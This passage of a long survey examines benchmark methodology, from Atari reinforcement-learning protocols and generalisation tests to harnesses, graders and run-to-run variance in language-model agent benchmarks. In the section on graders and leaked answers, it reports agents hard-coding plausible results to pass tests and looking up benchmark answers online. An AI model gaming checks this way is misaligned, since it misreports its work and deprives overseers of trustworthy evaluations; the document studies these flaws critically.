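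| C51 clearly beats DQN | Adam for DQN | Plausible ranges overlap |

Rainbow's lead over DQN is the most secure of these results. It was large enough to remain under stricter rules, and Tanaka and Mahmood's 100 runs of each agent also support it. It is less certain how much of the lead comes from Rainbow's six additions, because the published agents also differ in optimiser and exploration.

In the reruns, SimPLe, EBU and C51 were not clearly better than well-tuned versions of existing methods. This doesn't show that they are useless. SimPLe learned to play inside a simulated game and remained the better agent on half the games.

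Kielak raised Rainbow's median score from about 2% to 20% without a new algorithm, so 20% is the fairer starting point for judging the agents that followed. Some later progress in learning from little data holds up against this baseline, since EfficientZero passed 100% in 2021.

### The defaults in use today

Researchers who use a popular library's default settings run different versions of the test depending on the library. The table shows the defaults for Gymnasium's current v5 games and three other libraries.

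| Library | Ends an episode when a life is lost | Sticky-action probability | Frames per action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium | No | 0.25 | 4 | Minimal set |
| Dopamine | No | 0.25 | 4 | Minimal set |
| CleanRL | Yes | 0 | 4 | Minimal set |
| Stable-Baselines3 | Yes | 0 | 4 | Minimal set |

The life-loss settings match those in Castro's 2025 survey of the libraries. The information on Dopamine's sticky-action and action-set defaults comes from theovincent's *Atari of Dopamine*, a guide to reproducing Dopamine's setup. CleanRL uses Stable-Baselines3's wrappers, and the examples on its *Deep Q-Learning (DQN)* page use the older "NoFrameskip-v4" games, which have no sticky actions.

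Gymnasium and Dopamine follow the recommendations of Machado and colleagues on randomness and lives, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 keep the 2015 conventions. None of the four follows Machado and colleagues' advice to use all 18 actions. DQN scores from Dopamine and Stable-Baselines3 are produced under different versions of two of the three rules that Toromanoff and colleagues changed.

Life-loss termination also works differently in Stable-Baselines3 and Gymnasium. In Stable-Baselines3, the episode after a lost life continues the same game with the next life. Gymnasium's wrapper leaves the setting off by default, but a researcher who turns it on gets a new game after each lost life, as the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing* shows. An agent trained that way never plays its second or third life and sees much less of the later stages. The same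 wrapper does not clip rewards, although Castro's survey lists clipping as a Gymnasium default.

The ALE package contains two sets of defaults. The *ALE Vector Environment Guide* from the Farama Foundation gives a default sticky-action probability of 0 for the newer, faster interface that runs many games in parallel, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary v5 games. Researchers who switch to the faster interface will remove this randomness unless they set the probability themselves. The faster interface also clips rewards by default and presses fire at the start of games that need it. The name "v5" doesn't always refer to the same settings either. EnvPool, another fast library, uses it for games without sticky actions, and older Farama Foundation documentation described v5 games with a frame skip of five and all 18 actions.

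CleanRL's DQN trains for 10 million steps by default, one-fifth of the 50 million agent steps in the 2015 DQN paper. CleanRL's documentation repeats an old confusion between agent steps and emulator frames. It counts the paper's 50 million steps as frames and converts them to 12.5 million steps, which makes CleanRL's default look like four-fifths of the original training. CleanRL also replaces RMSProp with Adam and lowers the final rate of random actions from 10% to 1%, so its "DQN" baseline differs from the original in at least three ways that can change its score.

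*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) and three 2026 papers, *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, *Squeezing More from the Stream* and *ARROW*, also treat rewards differently from one another, so readers can't compare their scores directly, even on the same games.

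## Do agents and algorithms developed on Atari generalise?

Even when two papers follow identical settings, their scores don't show what an agent could do outside the games it trained on. Researchers have called Atari results "general" in support of three different claims:

- One algorithm can learn many games if researchers train it afresh on each.
- A trained agent can cope with changes to its game.
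- An algorithm tuned on Atari also works in other domains.

Under the standard protocol, researchers train a separate network for each game and test it on that same game. This tests only whether one algorithm can learn many games. It gives no evidence about performance in other domains and very little about performance in modified games, because the sticky actions used in the protocol alter only the timing of moves. Yet when Mnih and colleagues introduced DQN in 2015, they argued that agents must "generalize past experience to new situations".

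### Tuning games and test games

As a safeguard, the original ALE benchmarks separated tuning games from test games. Bellemare and colleagues tuned on Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders and kept the other 50 games for testing.

Machado and colleagues found in 2017 that later researchers had applied this split inconsistently. Some tuned their settings on the entire suite, and others tuned them separately for each game. Both practices weaken the claim that one algorithm can learn many games.

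Suppose a team tries 20 settings on all 57 games and keeps the one with the best overall score. Part of that setting's lead will come from lucky runs and quirks of those 57 games, so it will probably do less well on a new game. The team could measure this drop only if it had tuned on some of the games and held out the rest. Tuning each game separately gives even weaker evidence that the algorithm generalises, because it shows only that some setting works for each game. Anyone who wanted to use the algorithm on a new game would have to repeat the search.

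Machado and colleagues recommend returning to the split between training and test games. But the split protects less against overfitting than it did in 2013, because every new algorithm builds on earlier ones that became popular by scoring well on the supposedly unseen test games. DQN's designers also tuned on a different five games, with Pong and Breakout in place of Asterix and Freeway. A researcher who starts from DQN's settings and tunes on the original five therefore inherits choices that Mnih and colleagues made by looking at two of the test games.

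Testing on held-out Atari games also can't reveal whether a design choice suits Atari games in general but may not suit other environments. Reward clipping, for example, works on most Atari games because their designers awarded points in similar ways.

### Exploration bonuses beyond Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers can also tune an idea to one famous game. In 2016 Bellemare and colleagues tested their exploration bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. They read the player's location from the game's memory and counted the rooms each agent visited. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level, compared with two for the agent without it. They called this result "a strong indicator" that their method was useful for exploration.

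Other exploration bonuses followed, usually demonstrated on Montezuma's Revenge. Machado and colleagues noted in 2017 that none of them had meaningfully improved play in Pitfall, another game where rewards are hard to find.

*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) made a more controlled comparison. It used Rainbow as the learning algorithm throughout and changed only the bonus, so gains from a better learning algorithm could not be mistaken for gains from better exploration. It tested the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, on the seven games the 2016 paper identified as hard to explore, and on easier games.

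The recent bonuses brought no significant improvement on the hard games, or even on Montezuma's Revenge. On the easier games they sometimes lowered the score, and some did worse than choosing an occasional random action, as DQN does. A likely reason is that a bonus changes what the agent maximises. In a game that already gives rewards every few seconds, looking for unfamiliar screens can draw the agent away from scoring.

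Bellemare was an author of both papers. The agent still reached 15 rooms, but the later result makes that poor evidence for a general exploration method. Researchers can also conclude less from a held-out test when they report only one game, because a bonus might help one agent in that game and do nothing elsewhere.

### Changing the mode of a game

Many Atari cartridges let players choose a game mode and difficulty level with switches on the console. These options could change how objects behaved or introduce new actions. Machado and colleagues added them to the ALE in 2017, partly so that researchers could study whether skill in one version of a game helps in another. Before that, most attempts at transfer had moved knowledge between separate games, such as Space Invaders and the similar Demon Attack. These attempts covered about a dozen games and usually had to start with an expert network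 for each.

In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN in one mode of a game and tested it in others with the same basic objects and rules. They found that DQN overfitted, learning details of its training mode that did not help in the new ones.

They then tried regularisation, a family of techniques long used in supervised learning that discourage a network from fitting such details, for example by penalising large weights. To measure the benefit, they tested trained agents in a new mode, both with no further practice and with fine-tuning, in which the agent starts from its trained network and continues learning in the new mode. Regularisation produced features that were more useful as a starting point, and agents needed much less practice to learn the new mode.

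Faster relearning is valuable, but it is a weaker ability than coping with a change immediately. The drop in score is also hard to interpret, because some modes are more difficult than the original and a person might do worse in them too.

### Making the games easier

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by making games easier or changing details that should not matter. Its software, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while the game runs.

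Six deep learning agents (DQN, C51, PPO, IMPALA and two newer relatives of DQN) learned only the original games, and their networks stayed fixed during the test. Across 17 games and 32 variations, every agent's overall score fell significantly.

To check that the changes were easy, the researchers also recruited people online. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played a variation of it for 15 minutes. The study covered 15 games with one variation each. The main text gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134, and the paper doesn't explain the second figure. According to the appendix, 160 people finished and 128 remained after the researchers removed those who stopped playing or had technical trouble, so the results are based on 128 people.

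The table shows raw scores on the original game and then on the variation.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stays still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
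| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

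People improved on 13 of the 15 games, on 11 of them dramatically. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where Blüml and colleagues suspect tiredness or routes that players had learned for the old maze. IMPALA coped best of the six agents, but after subtracting what random play earns, it still lost more than half its score on ten of the 15 games. Its raw score also fell on nine of those ten. In Bowling, the raw score rose from 45 to 62, but random play scores about 90 on that variation.

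### The Pong agent that watches its opponent

The Pong result has the clearest explanation. The computer-controlled paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's, and an agent can return shots by lining up with its opponent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered that agents learn this shortcut.

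Importance maps, a common way of inspecting networks, had failed to reveal it. These maps mark the parts of the picture that most affect an agent's choice. For Pong, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested sensible play, but they could not show how the agent used each object.

HackAtari exposes the shortcut by breaking the link between the opponent and the ball. The software holds the opponent at its previous height whenever the ball travels towards the agent, which is when the agent needs to know where the ball is going. The change does not make the opponent harder to beat, but DQN's average result went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15.

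### How strong is the comparison with people?

The choice of variations exaggerates the contrast. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the ten-of-15 result can't be used to estimate how often changing a game would halve IMPALA's score. Agents did well on other variations in the study. PPO scored slightly higher in Breakout when all the bricks turned red, and DQN's score in Star Gunner almost quadrupled when some of the enemies stopped moving.

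The people also had 15 minutes to learn the variation, while the agents could not learn from it at all. Everyone played the original game first, and no control group kept playing it for the last 15 minutes, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The averages are also uncertain because only eight or nine people played each game. The 95% interval for Frostbite after the change runs from 1,369 to 15,306.

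The change in a player's score doesn't show how well they played. In Pong, people still lost by 12 points after the game was changed, whereas IMPALA won by six. In Space Invaders, DQN's score fell by 89% but was still higher than the people's. IMPALA's overall score on the variations also stayed above that of the professional testers used as the reference. The study shows that people adapt better to these changes, but it doesn't show that they play the changed games better.

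The problem in Kangaroo and Seaquest is a mismatch between the score and the aim of the game, rather than a misleading cue as in Pong. The player in Kangaroo is a mother trying to reach her joey, but she also earns points by punching monkeys, and the agents had learned to do that instead. Removing the monkeys makes her journey safe but takes away the agents' main source of points. Similarly, a Seaquest player with no enemies to shoot has to score by rescuing divers. Both changes simplify the task as a person understands it, but not the task the agents had learned from the score.

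### A smaller drop in a later study

Some of the same researchers later reported much milder results. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained PPO from pixels on 13 games, with five seeds per game, and tested it on ten HackAtari variations. Its score fell by only 7% overall. In Pong, it scored 17 whether the opponent was visible or hidden.

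The 2026 agents may still have learned the shortcut, although that seems to contradict the account of it, since Blüml and colleagues had written that hiding the opponent also hurts agents. An agent might rely on the opponent when it can see one and follow the ball when it cannot. The opponent that stands still could then mislead the agent even if a hidden one does not, but nobody tested the 2026 agents against it.

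Most of the difference between the two headline results comes from the choice of variations and the way the researchers combined them. Four variations appear in both studies:

| Change | PPO in 2025 | PPO in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amidar: pig enemies | 1,052 → 1,313 | 578 → 591 |
| Boxing: players swap positions | 99 → 57 | 92 → 91 |
| Frostbite: floes line up and stay still | 301 → 9 | 285 → 46 |
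| Ms. Pac-Man: another new maze | 7,225 → 326 | 3,907 → 466 |

The studies agree on every game except Boxing. The 7% figure is an interquartile mean, which drops the lowest quarter of runs. Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man make up a fifth of the runs, so the figure largely excludes the collapses in both games.

The pixel agent, PPO, did much worse on another test in the 2026 study, in which Derstroff and colleagues trimmed part of the empty border around the picture. This removed nothing from the game and shifted it by an amount a person would hardly notice. PPO lost 88% of its score, falling from 205 to 9 in Breakout and from 17 to −19 in Pong. The result fits that of the three-pixel change in Space Invaders, and suggests that these networks had learned to respond to objects at particular places on the screen.

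Giving the agent a list of objects instead of a picture did not solve this by itself. Agents given each object's position on the screen still lost 44% to 50% when the picture shifted. Those given positions relative to the player lost 5% or less, because moving everything together leaves those distances unchanged. The designers had built in the knowledge that absolute position rarely matters, and their software read the objects' positions from the game's memory.

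Blüml and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. Agents that worked with lists of objects were hardly affected by new colours, but most failed when the objects behaved differently. The best of these agents, which made decisions with a readable decision tree, lost less than 30% of its performance on nine of the 15 games.

### Did the agents have any reason to learn otherwise?

One objection to these tests is that the agents did what they were trained to do. In ordinary Pong the opponent always follows the ball, so an agent that watches the opponent can win as reliably as one that watches the ball. Both earn the same reward, so nothing in training favours the policy that a person would call correct. An agent can also rely on a fixed maze, a white ball, or a picture that never moves without losing reward in training. People ignore such details because they have seen many balls and screens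 before they play, whereas the agents had seen only one game.

This is a good defence of the learning algorithms. It makes little sense to blame DQN for not learning a distinction that made no difference in training, and "not even close to human intelligence" is a broad conclusion to draw from that failure. But the objection also undermines the claim that a high score shows an agent has understood the game. If training cannot separate the two ways of playing Pong, a test in the same version of the game cannot separate them either.

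None of these three studies trained an agent on several variations, including some where the opponent is an unreliable guide, and then tested it on variations it had never met. If an agent trained this way still failed, the algorithm would be at fault and not just the lack of variety. More variety may not be enough, however. Blüml and colleagues cite a 2022 study by di Langosco and colleagues in which agents learned the wrong goal despite training on many different software-generated levels.

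### From Atari to simulated robots

An algorithm that learns brittle policies could still be useful in another domain, since engineers can retrain it there. Engineers want to know whether it will work without weeks of new tuning. Hessel and colleagues tested this in 2019 with an agent that replaced several Atari conventions with learned or adaptive components.

They took that agent and a similar one with the usual Atari heuristics to the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physical control problems. They trained each agent from scratch on 28 tasks, with eight seeds per task, and kept the Atari settings except where the new tasks required changes. The agents received lists of numbers instead of pictures, so they didn't need convolutional layers, and they had to output continuous values instead of choosing among joystick positions.

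On average, the adaptive agent did much better than the agent with the Atari heuristics. It matched or beat that agent on all ten tasks where they differed most, and was rarely worse on the other 18. It also had a better overall score than an agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks, although the tuned agent did better on a few of them.

On Atari, the same replacements had brought little overall benefit, and clipping had beaten Pop-Art. A researcher looking only at Atari scores would have had a reason to keep clipping and no strong reason to drop the other heuristics. The drawbacks of those choices appeared only in tests outside Atari.

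Clipping cannot have caused that gap directly, because rewards in the Control Suite already lie between 0 and 1 and clipping leaves them unchanged. The gap must come from the other differences: the fixed discount factor, the fixed four-step actions, the lack of memory, or the lack of return rescaling. Hessel and colleagues changed all of these together on the new tasks, so their results don't show which mattered most.

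The discount factor may be one setting that transfers poorly from Atari to other tasks. When the adaptive agent learned its own discount factor on Atari, its horizon grew to almost 1,000 decisions or more in Robotank, Bank Heist and Tutankham but shrank in Surround and Double Dunk. The usual value of 0.99 fixes the horizon at 100 decisions for every task. That is a workable compromise across the Atari games, but there is no reason to expect it to suit a simulated robot.

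The experiment is a limited test of generality because the Control Suite is a single benchmark with its own regularities, including rewards that its designers had already put on a common scale. An agent that does well on both Atari and the Control Suite might still need tuning for a third domain.

An idea can also carry over more easily than a finished algorithm. Derstroff and colleagues took their relative positions from Atari to a simulated table-football game, where their agent scored about 49,700 of 50,000 goals against a standard PPO agent. For this game, they changed the learning settings and measured positions from the ball instead of the player. Someone has to choose that reference object, and the choice can greatly affect performance. In a simple game of tag, the agent caught its target 22.4 times per episode when it measured positions from itself, but only 0.7 times when it measured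 them from an irrelevant moving object.

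## Do the same problems occur in tests of language-model agents?

A test of a language-model agent has a task, a harness, tools, limits and a grader. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the task is a bug report from a real software project, and the agent must change the project's code to fix the bug. The harness sends the report to a language model along with a list of tools, such as a command line. The model replies with a tool call, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. An automatic grader then runs unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the new code works.

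*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent as the model and harness together. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness determines how much of the agent's history is included in its input, much as the frame stack did for DQN. But most Atari agents start with random weights and train on the game used to test them, while a language model has already had broad training and usually keeps the same weights throughout the test.

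### What the harness lets the model remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a close modern relative of the ALE. The ARC Prize Foundation launched this set of 135 puzzle games in March 2026. On each turn the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses an action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. It has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the agent took (a) compared with a human baseline (h):

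level score = (h / a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on a level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score 0, and later levels count for more. The text of the foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), caps the level score at 115%, but the formula printed there would allow 132%. The official scorer uses 115%, according to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness that works with images.

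The best model at ARC-AGI-3's launch scored 0.5%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on the semi-private games, which the foundation keeps unpublished for official scores. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed much of the difficulty to the harness. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

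OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two changes and tested only its own model, so the result doesn't show which change mattered more or whether other companies' models would gain as much.

News coverage compared OpenAI's new score of 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores probably come from different sets of games. OpenAI's score came from the easier public games. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had quadrupled the record, and 30.2% is about four times the 7.8% scored on the semi-private games, which suggests that Opus 5 was tested on those.

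In September the foundation tested a newer model with two harnesses on the semi-private games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter keeps its reasoning and condenses long conversations. These scores and total costs come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
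|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Changing the harness raised scores by 36 to 60 percentage points with the same model. It also changed the measured effect of reasoning effort. Going from medium to maximum effort raised the score by 24 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a provider adapter by December.

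Tests that use ordinary video games show a similar effect. In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), more than three-quarters of the models often scored nothing in the puzzle game Sokoban or the courtroom game Ace Attorney without a harness, so their scores barely distinguished them. A harness with perception and memory modules raised scores and made them less variable. In grid games such as Sokoban, the perception module reads the positions of objects from the game's software, so the model does not have to interpret the picture.

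The harnesses being compared can also differ in several ways at once. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares a basic harness with a "guided memory" harness in the game Craftax. The second harness organises the model's notes and gives strategic advice, so a higher score would not show that memory alone had helped.

### Is the harness part of the agent?

In March the foundation argued against using special harnesses for official scores. It had hired researchers to build general harnesses while looking at three public games, then tested them on the rest of the public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that such harnesses contain human solutions that don't carry over to new games, much as settings tuned on a few Atari games may not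 suit the others.

That objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, because general memory settings contain no strategy for these games. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet told The Decoder that settings are fair if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered this acceptable if they report the settings and cost.

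A harness can also be a legitimate part of a product, unlike an Atari agent's frame stack. The Standard harness is better for comparing models under common rules, while the Provider Adapter is better for predicting what a customer will get. The Provider Adapter is also closer to the test that people took, since they could remember their thoughts from the previous turn.

Even using the same harness for every model can favour some models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 tests of nine models on nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Claude models did better with a harness called BrowserUse and OpenAI models did better with one called SeeAct, so testing every model with only one of these would have favoured one company. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark also beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on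 CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, and in 11 of 12 on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified.

The information a harness gives an agent about its task can matter more than the size of the model. Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents four scientific tasks, such as using pictures to estimate how far away galaxies are. On three of these, the best approach was to find and run a specialised model that other scientists had published. The researchers varied the instructions, the use of reasoning, requests to check the answer, the time limit and the size of the language model. They ran each of the 432 combinations five times on every task.

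On those three tasks, instructions had the largest effect on the score. But the size of an effect depends on the range tested. The instructions ranged from no extra help to a complete recipe for the task, while the three language models all came from the Qwen3.5 family. With a wider range of models, the choice of model might have had a larger effect than the instructions.

None of the comparisons by OpenAI, the ARC Prize Foundation and Kapoor and colleagues varies how many actions the model commits to before it sees the result, which would be the direct counterpart to the frame-skip experiments. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-3 agent that sends its actions in short batches, but the high score of the whole system doesn't show how much batching contributed.

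### Limits on actions, time and cost

The ARC Prize Foundation stops an agent that uses more than five times as many actions as a human on a level. It expects this limit to make little difference, because an agent that used that many actions would earn less than 4% for the level anyway.

The limit can lower an agent's score by far more than that, because the agent also loses all the later levels. Suppose a game has five levels, weighted from 1 to 5, and an agent needs six times the human number of actions on the first but matches the baseline on the rest. Without the limit, it would score (1/36 + 14) / 15, or about 94%. With the limit, it scores 0. The foundation's estimate therefore assumes that an agent that explores slowly at first will also be slow later. The proposed Atari rule that ends a game after five minutes without a reward has a similar weakness.

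Time limits can also change the gap between models. Wiedmann and colleagues gave their agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes. With more time, all three Qwen models finished more often, but the average score of finished runs rose for the largest model and fell for the two smaller ones. Extra time could lower these averages just by letting weak attempts finish, but the pattern largely held among combinations that finished under every limit. The researchers suggest that a weaker agent may use the extra time to continue with a bad approach. On Atari, by contrast, a longer limit gave good agents more time to collect points.

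The effect of the time limit also varied between companies' models. For Claude Sonnet 5, it mattered more than any of the other four factors, including the instructions.

Higher reasoning effort doesn't reliably help either. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Higher effort left accuracy unchanged or reduced it in 21 of them.

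Published scores also differ because agents run under different computing limits. Entrants in the ARC-AGI-3 competition must run their agents offline on one graphics processor within nine hours, while companies test their models without such limits. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) therefore lists the two kinds of result separately. Frieder's system, built on a compressed open model, scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on different games, at a cost of almost $19,000, so the difference between the two scores does not measure how much better Astra is.

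### Graders that reward something else

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular tests of agents. Seven had flaws that could make the grader wrong about whether an agent had completed the task. Seven had flaws in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts that let an agent succeed without the skill being tested. These are some of the errors they report:

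| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Airline | Empty replies pass when the right response is to refuse a request | An agent that returns nothing passes 38% of tasks |
| KernelBench | Automatically generated tests miss some errors in code | Success rate is 31 percentage points too high |
| WebArena | Text matching accepts some wrong answers | Performance is overestimated by 5.2% |
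| SWE-bench Verified | Unit tests miss some faulty repairs | 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions are wrong |

On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing beat one based on GPT-4o, which passed 35% of the tasks. Similarly, in the Atari game Tennis, an agent that never serves outscores the human tester. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a test of software work, without completing any task.

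Agents sometimes exploit weak graders. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the records of their tests for suspicious behaviour, and checked a sample by hand. In tests of scientific programming and reproducing research, they found several agents that had written plausible results directly into their code to pass.

A grader can also give the same score to outcomes that differ in important ways, as reward clipping did with pellets and ghosts. Kapoor and colleagues point out that tests of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details. These grading errors affect the published score, whereas clipping affected what Atari agents learned. They would affect a language model's learning only if developers trained it on that benchmark or a similar one, which neither Zhu nor Kapoor and colleagues set out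 to measure.

ARC-AGI-3 also has a mismatch between the agent's goal and its score. The official prompt includes "Your goal is to win", and OpenAI reports that models are not told how they will be scored. A model that carefully explores each level and wins the whole game with twice the baseline number of actions has followed its instructions but scores 25%.

Broken software can also lower scores, as the hangs in the Atari game BattleZone did. On three of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues studied, agents ran into at least one obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in about 40% of failed tasks. They might have failed some of those tasks even without the obstacles.

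The need for an automatic grader also limits which tasks a benchmark can include. The ALE's designers could use games with a score on the screen, but much real work has no natural score. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that a computer could grade all the tasks in a well-known set from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It adds that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so success on them may overstate how well agents do other work.

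### Public tasks and leaked answers

The ARC Prize Foundation published a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 by repeating recorded human moves. This is the closest counterpart to replaying a fixed sequence of Atari moves. The foundation wanted to show why it does not count scores on the public games as evidence of progress.

Agents can also look up answers during a test. In AssistantBench, a test of web research, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases of an agent finding the benchmark's answers online. They also found that a harness supplied with τ-bench included real test questions among its worked examples, so they discarded their results from that harness. They discovered both problems only when they examined records of the agents' actions.

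Memorisation during training is harder to prove. While testing Gemini 3 on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning included the colours used for each number in ARC puzzles. The prompt had not mentioned the colours or the name of the test. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC puzzles or discussions of them, but it doesn't show that the model had seen the private answers.

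The foundation suspects a subtler problem, in which developers generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on those. Keeping the test questions secret would not prevent this, so for ARC-AGI-3 the foundation made the private games different from the public ones. Sticky actions never introduced such a difference between training and test games in Atari. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on unpublished games, so replaying published solutions can't explain its score. The score alone can't rule out training on similar games.

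### Which people set the standard?

ARC-AGI-3 avoids one weakness of the Atari comparison, because people and models both play each game for the first time. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, the foundation ranked the people who completed it by how few actions they took and used the upper median as the baseline. If four or five people completed the level, the baseline was the third-best result.

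A score of 100% therefore describes a typical successful player, because people who gave up don't affect the baseline. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48%. By that estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% was only moderately below the human average. OpenAI had an interest in a lower human standard, but a large gap between the average tester's score and 100% is plausible given how the foundation calculates the baseline.

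The foundation also paid people $5 for each game they finished, but nothing extra for using fewer actions. They might have used fewer if they had been paid to. People had about 20 minutes per game, while the score doesn't include the time a model spends thinking between actions. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it played efficiently, but it didn't necessarily use less time or effort.

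METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It was about 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

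*BRIDGE* (2026) reports that the people METR timed knew the subject but had no background on the particular task. Someone who already knew a company's code might finish much faster, and a model's time horizon measured against that person would be shorter. If lack of background doubled every human completion time, it would also double every model's horizon, but the seven-month doubling time would stay the same. The trend is therefore less sensitive to this problem than any single horizon.

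An error that varied with the length of the task would still distort the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that the time a task takes people was, overall, a good guide to its difficulty for AI. But the relationship had a noticeable kink for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so one smooth curve doesn't describe every length of task equally well.

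### Rankings from a single run

An agent can get very different scores on repeated attempts at the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work with business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at a task and 0.10 on another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. If a researcher reported only one attempt per model, the choice of attempt could decide which model looked better on that task.

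Across the four scientific tasks that Wiedmann and colleagues set, 42% of the combinations finished in some of their five runs but not in others. Among finished runs that made a real attempt, differences between combinations explained only 46.1% of the variation in scores. The other 53.9% came from repeating the same combination. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k runs is

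reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the reliability of one run. With ρ at 0.461, five runs give 2.305 / 2.844, or about 0.81. This fits the researchers' conclusion that about five runs are enough to tell combinations apart on average, although the score for any single combination remains uncertain.

Averaging over many tasks hides some of this variation. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that one coding agent's overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100 across five runs. Yet on 16 of the 32 test cases, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others.

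Even on a large benchmark, the remaining variation can be as big as a typical claimed improvement. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two harnesses. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they selected. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. If two agents' scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a lead of two or three points when each agent is run once could easily be due to chance.

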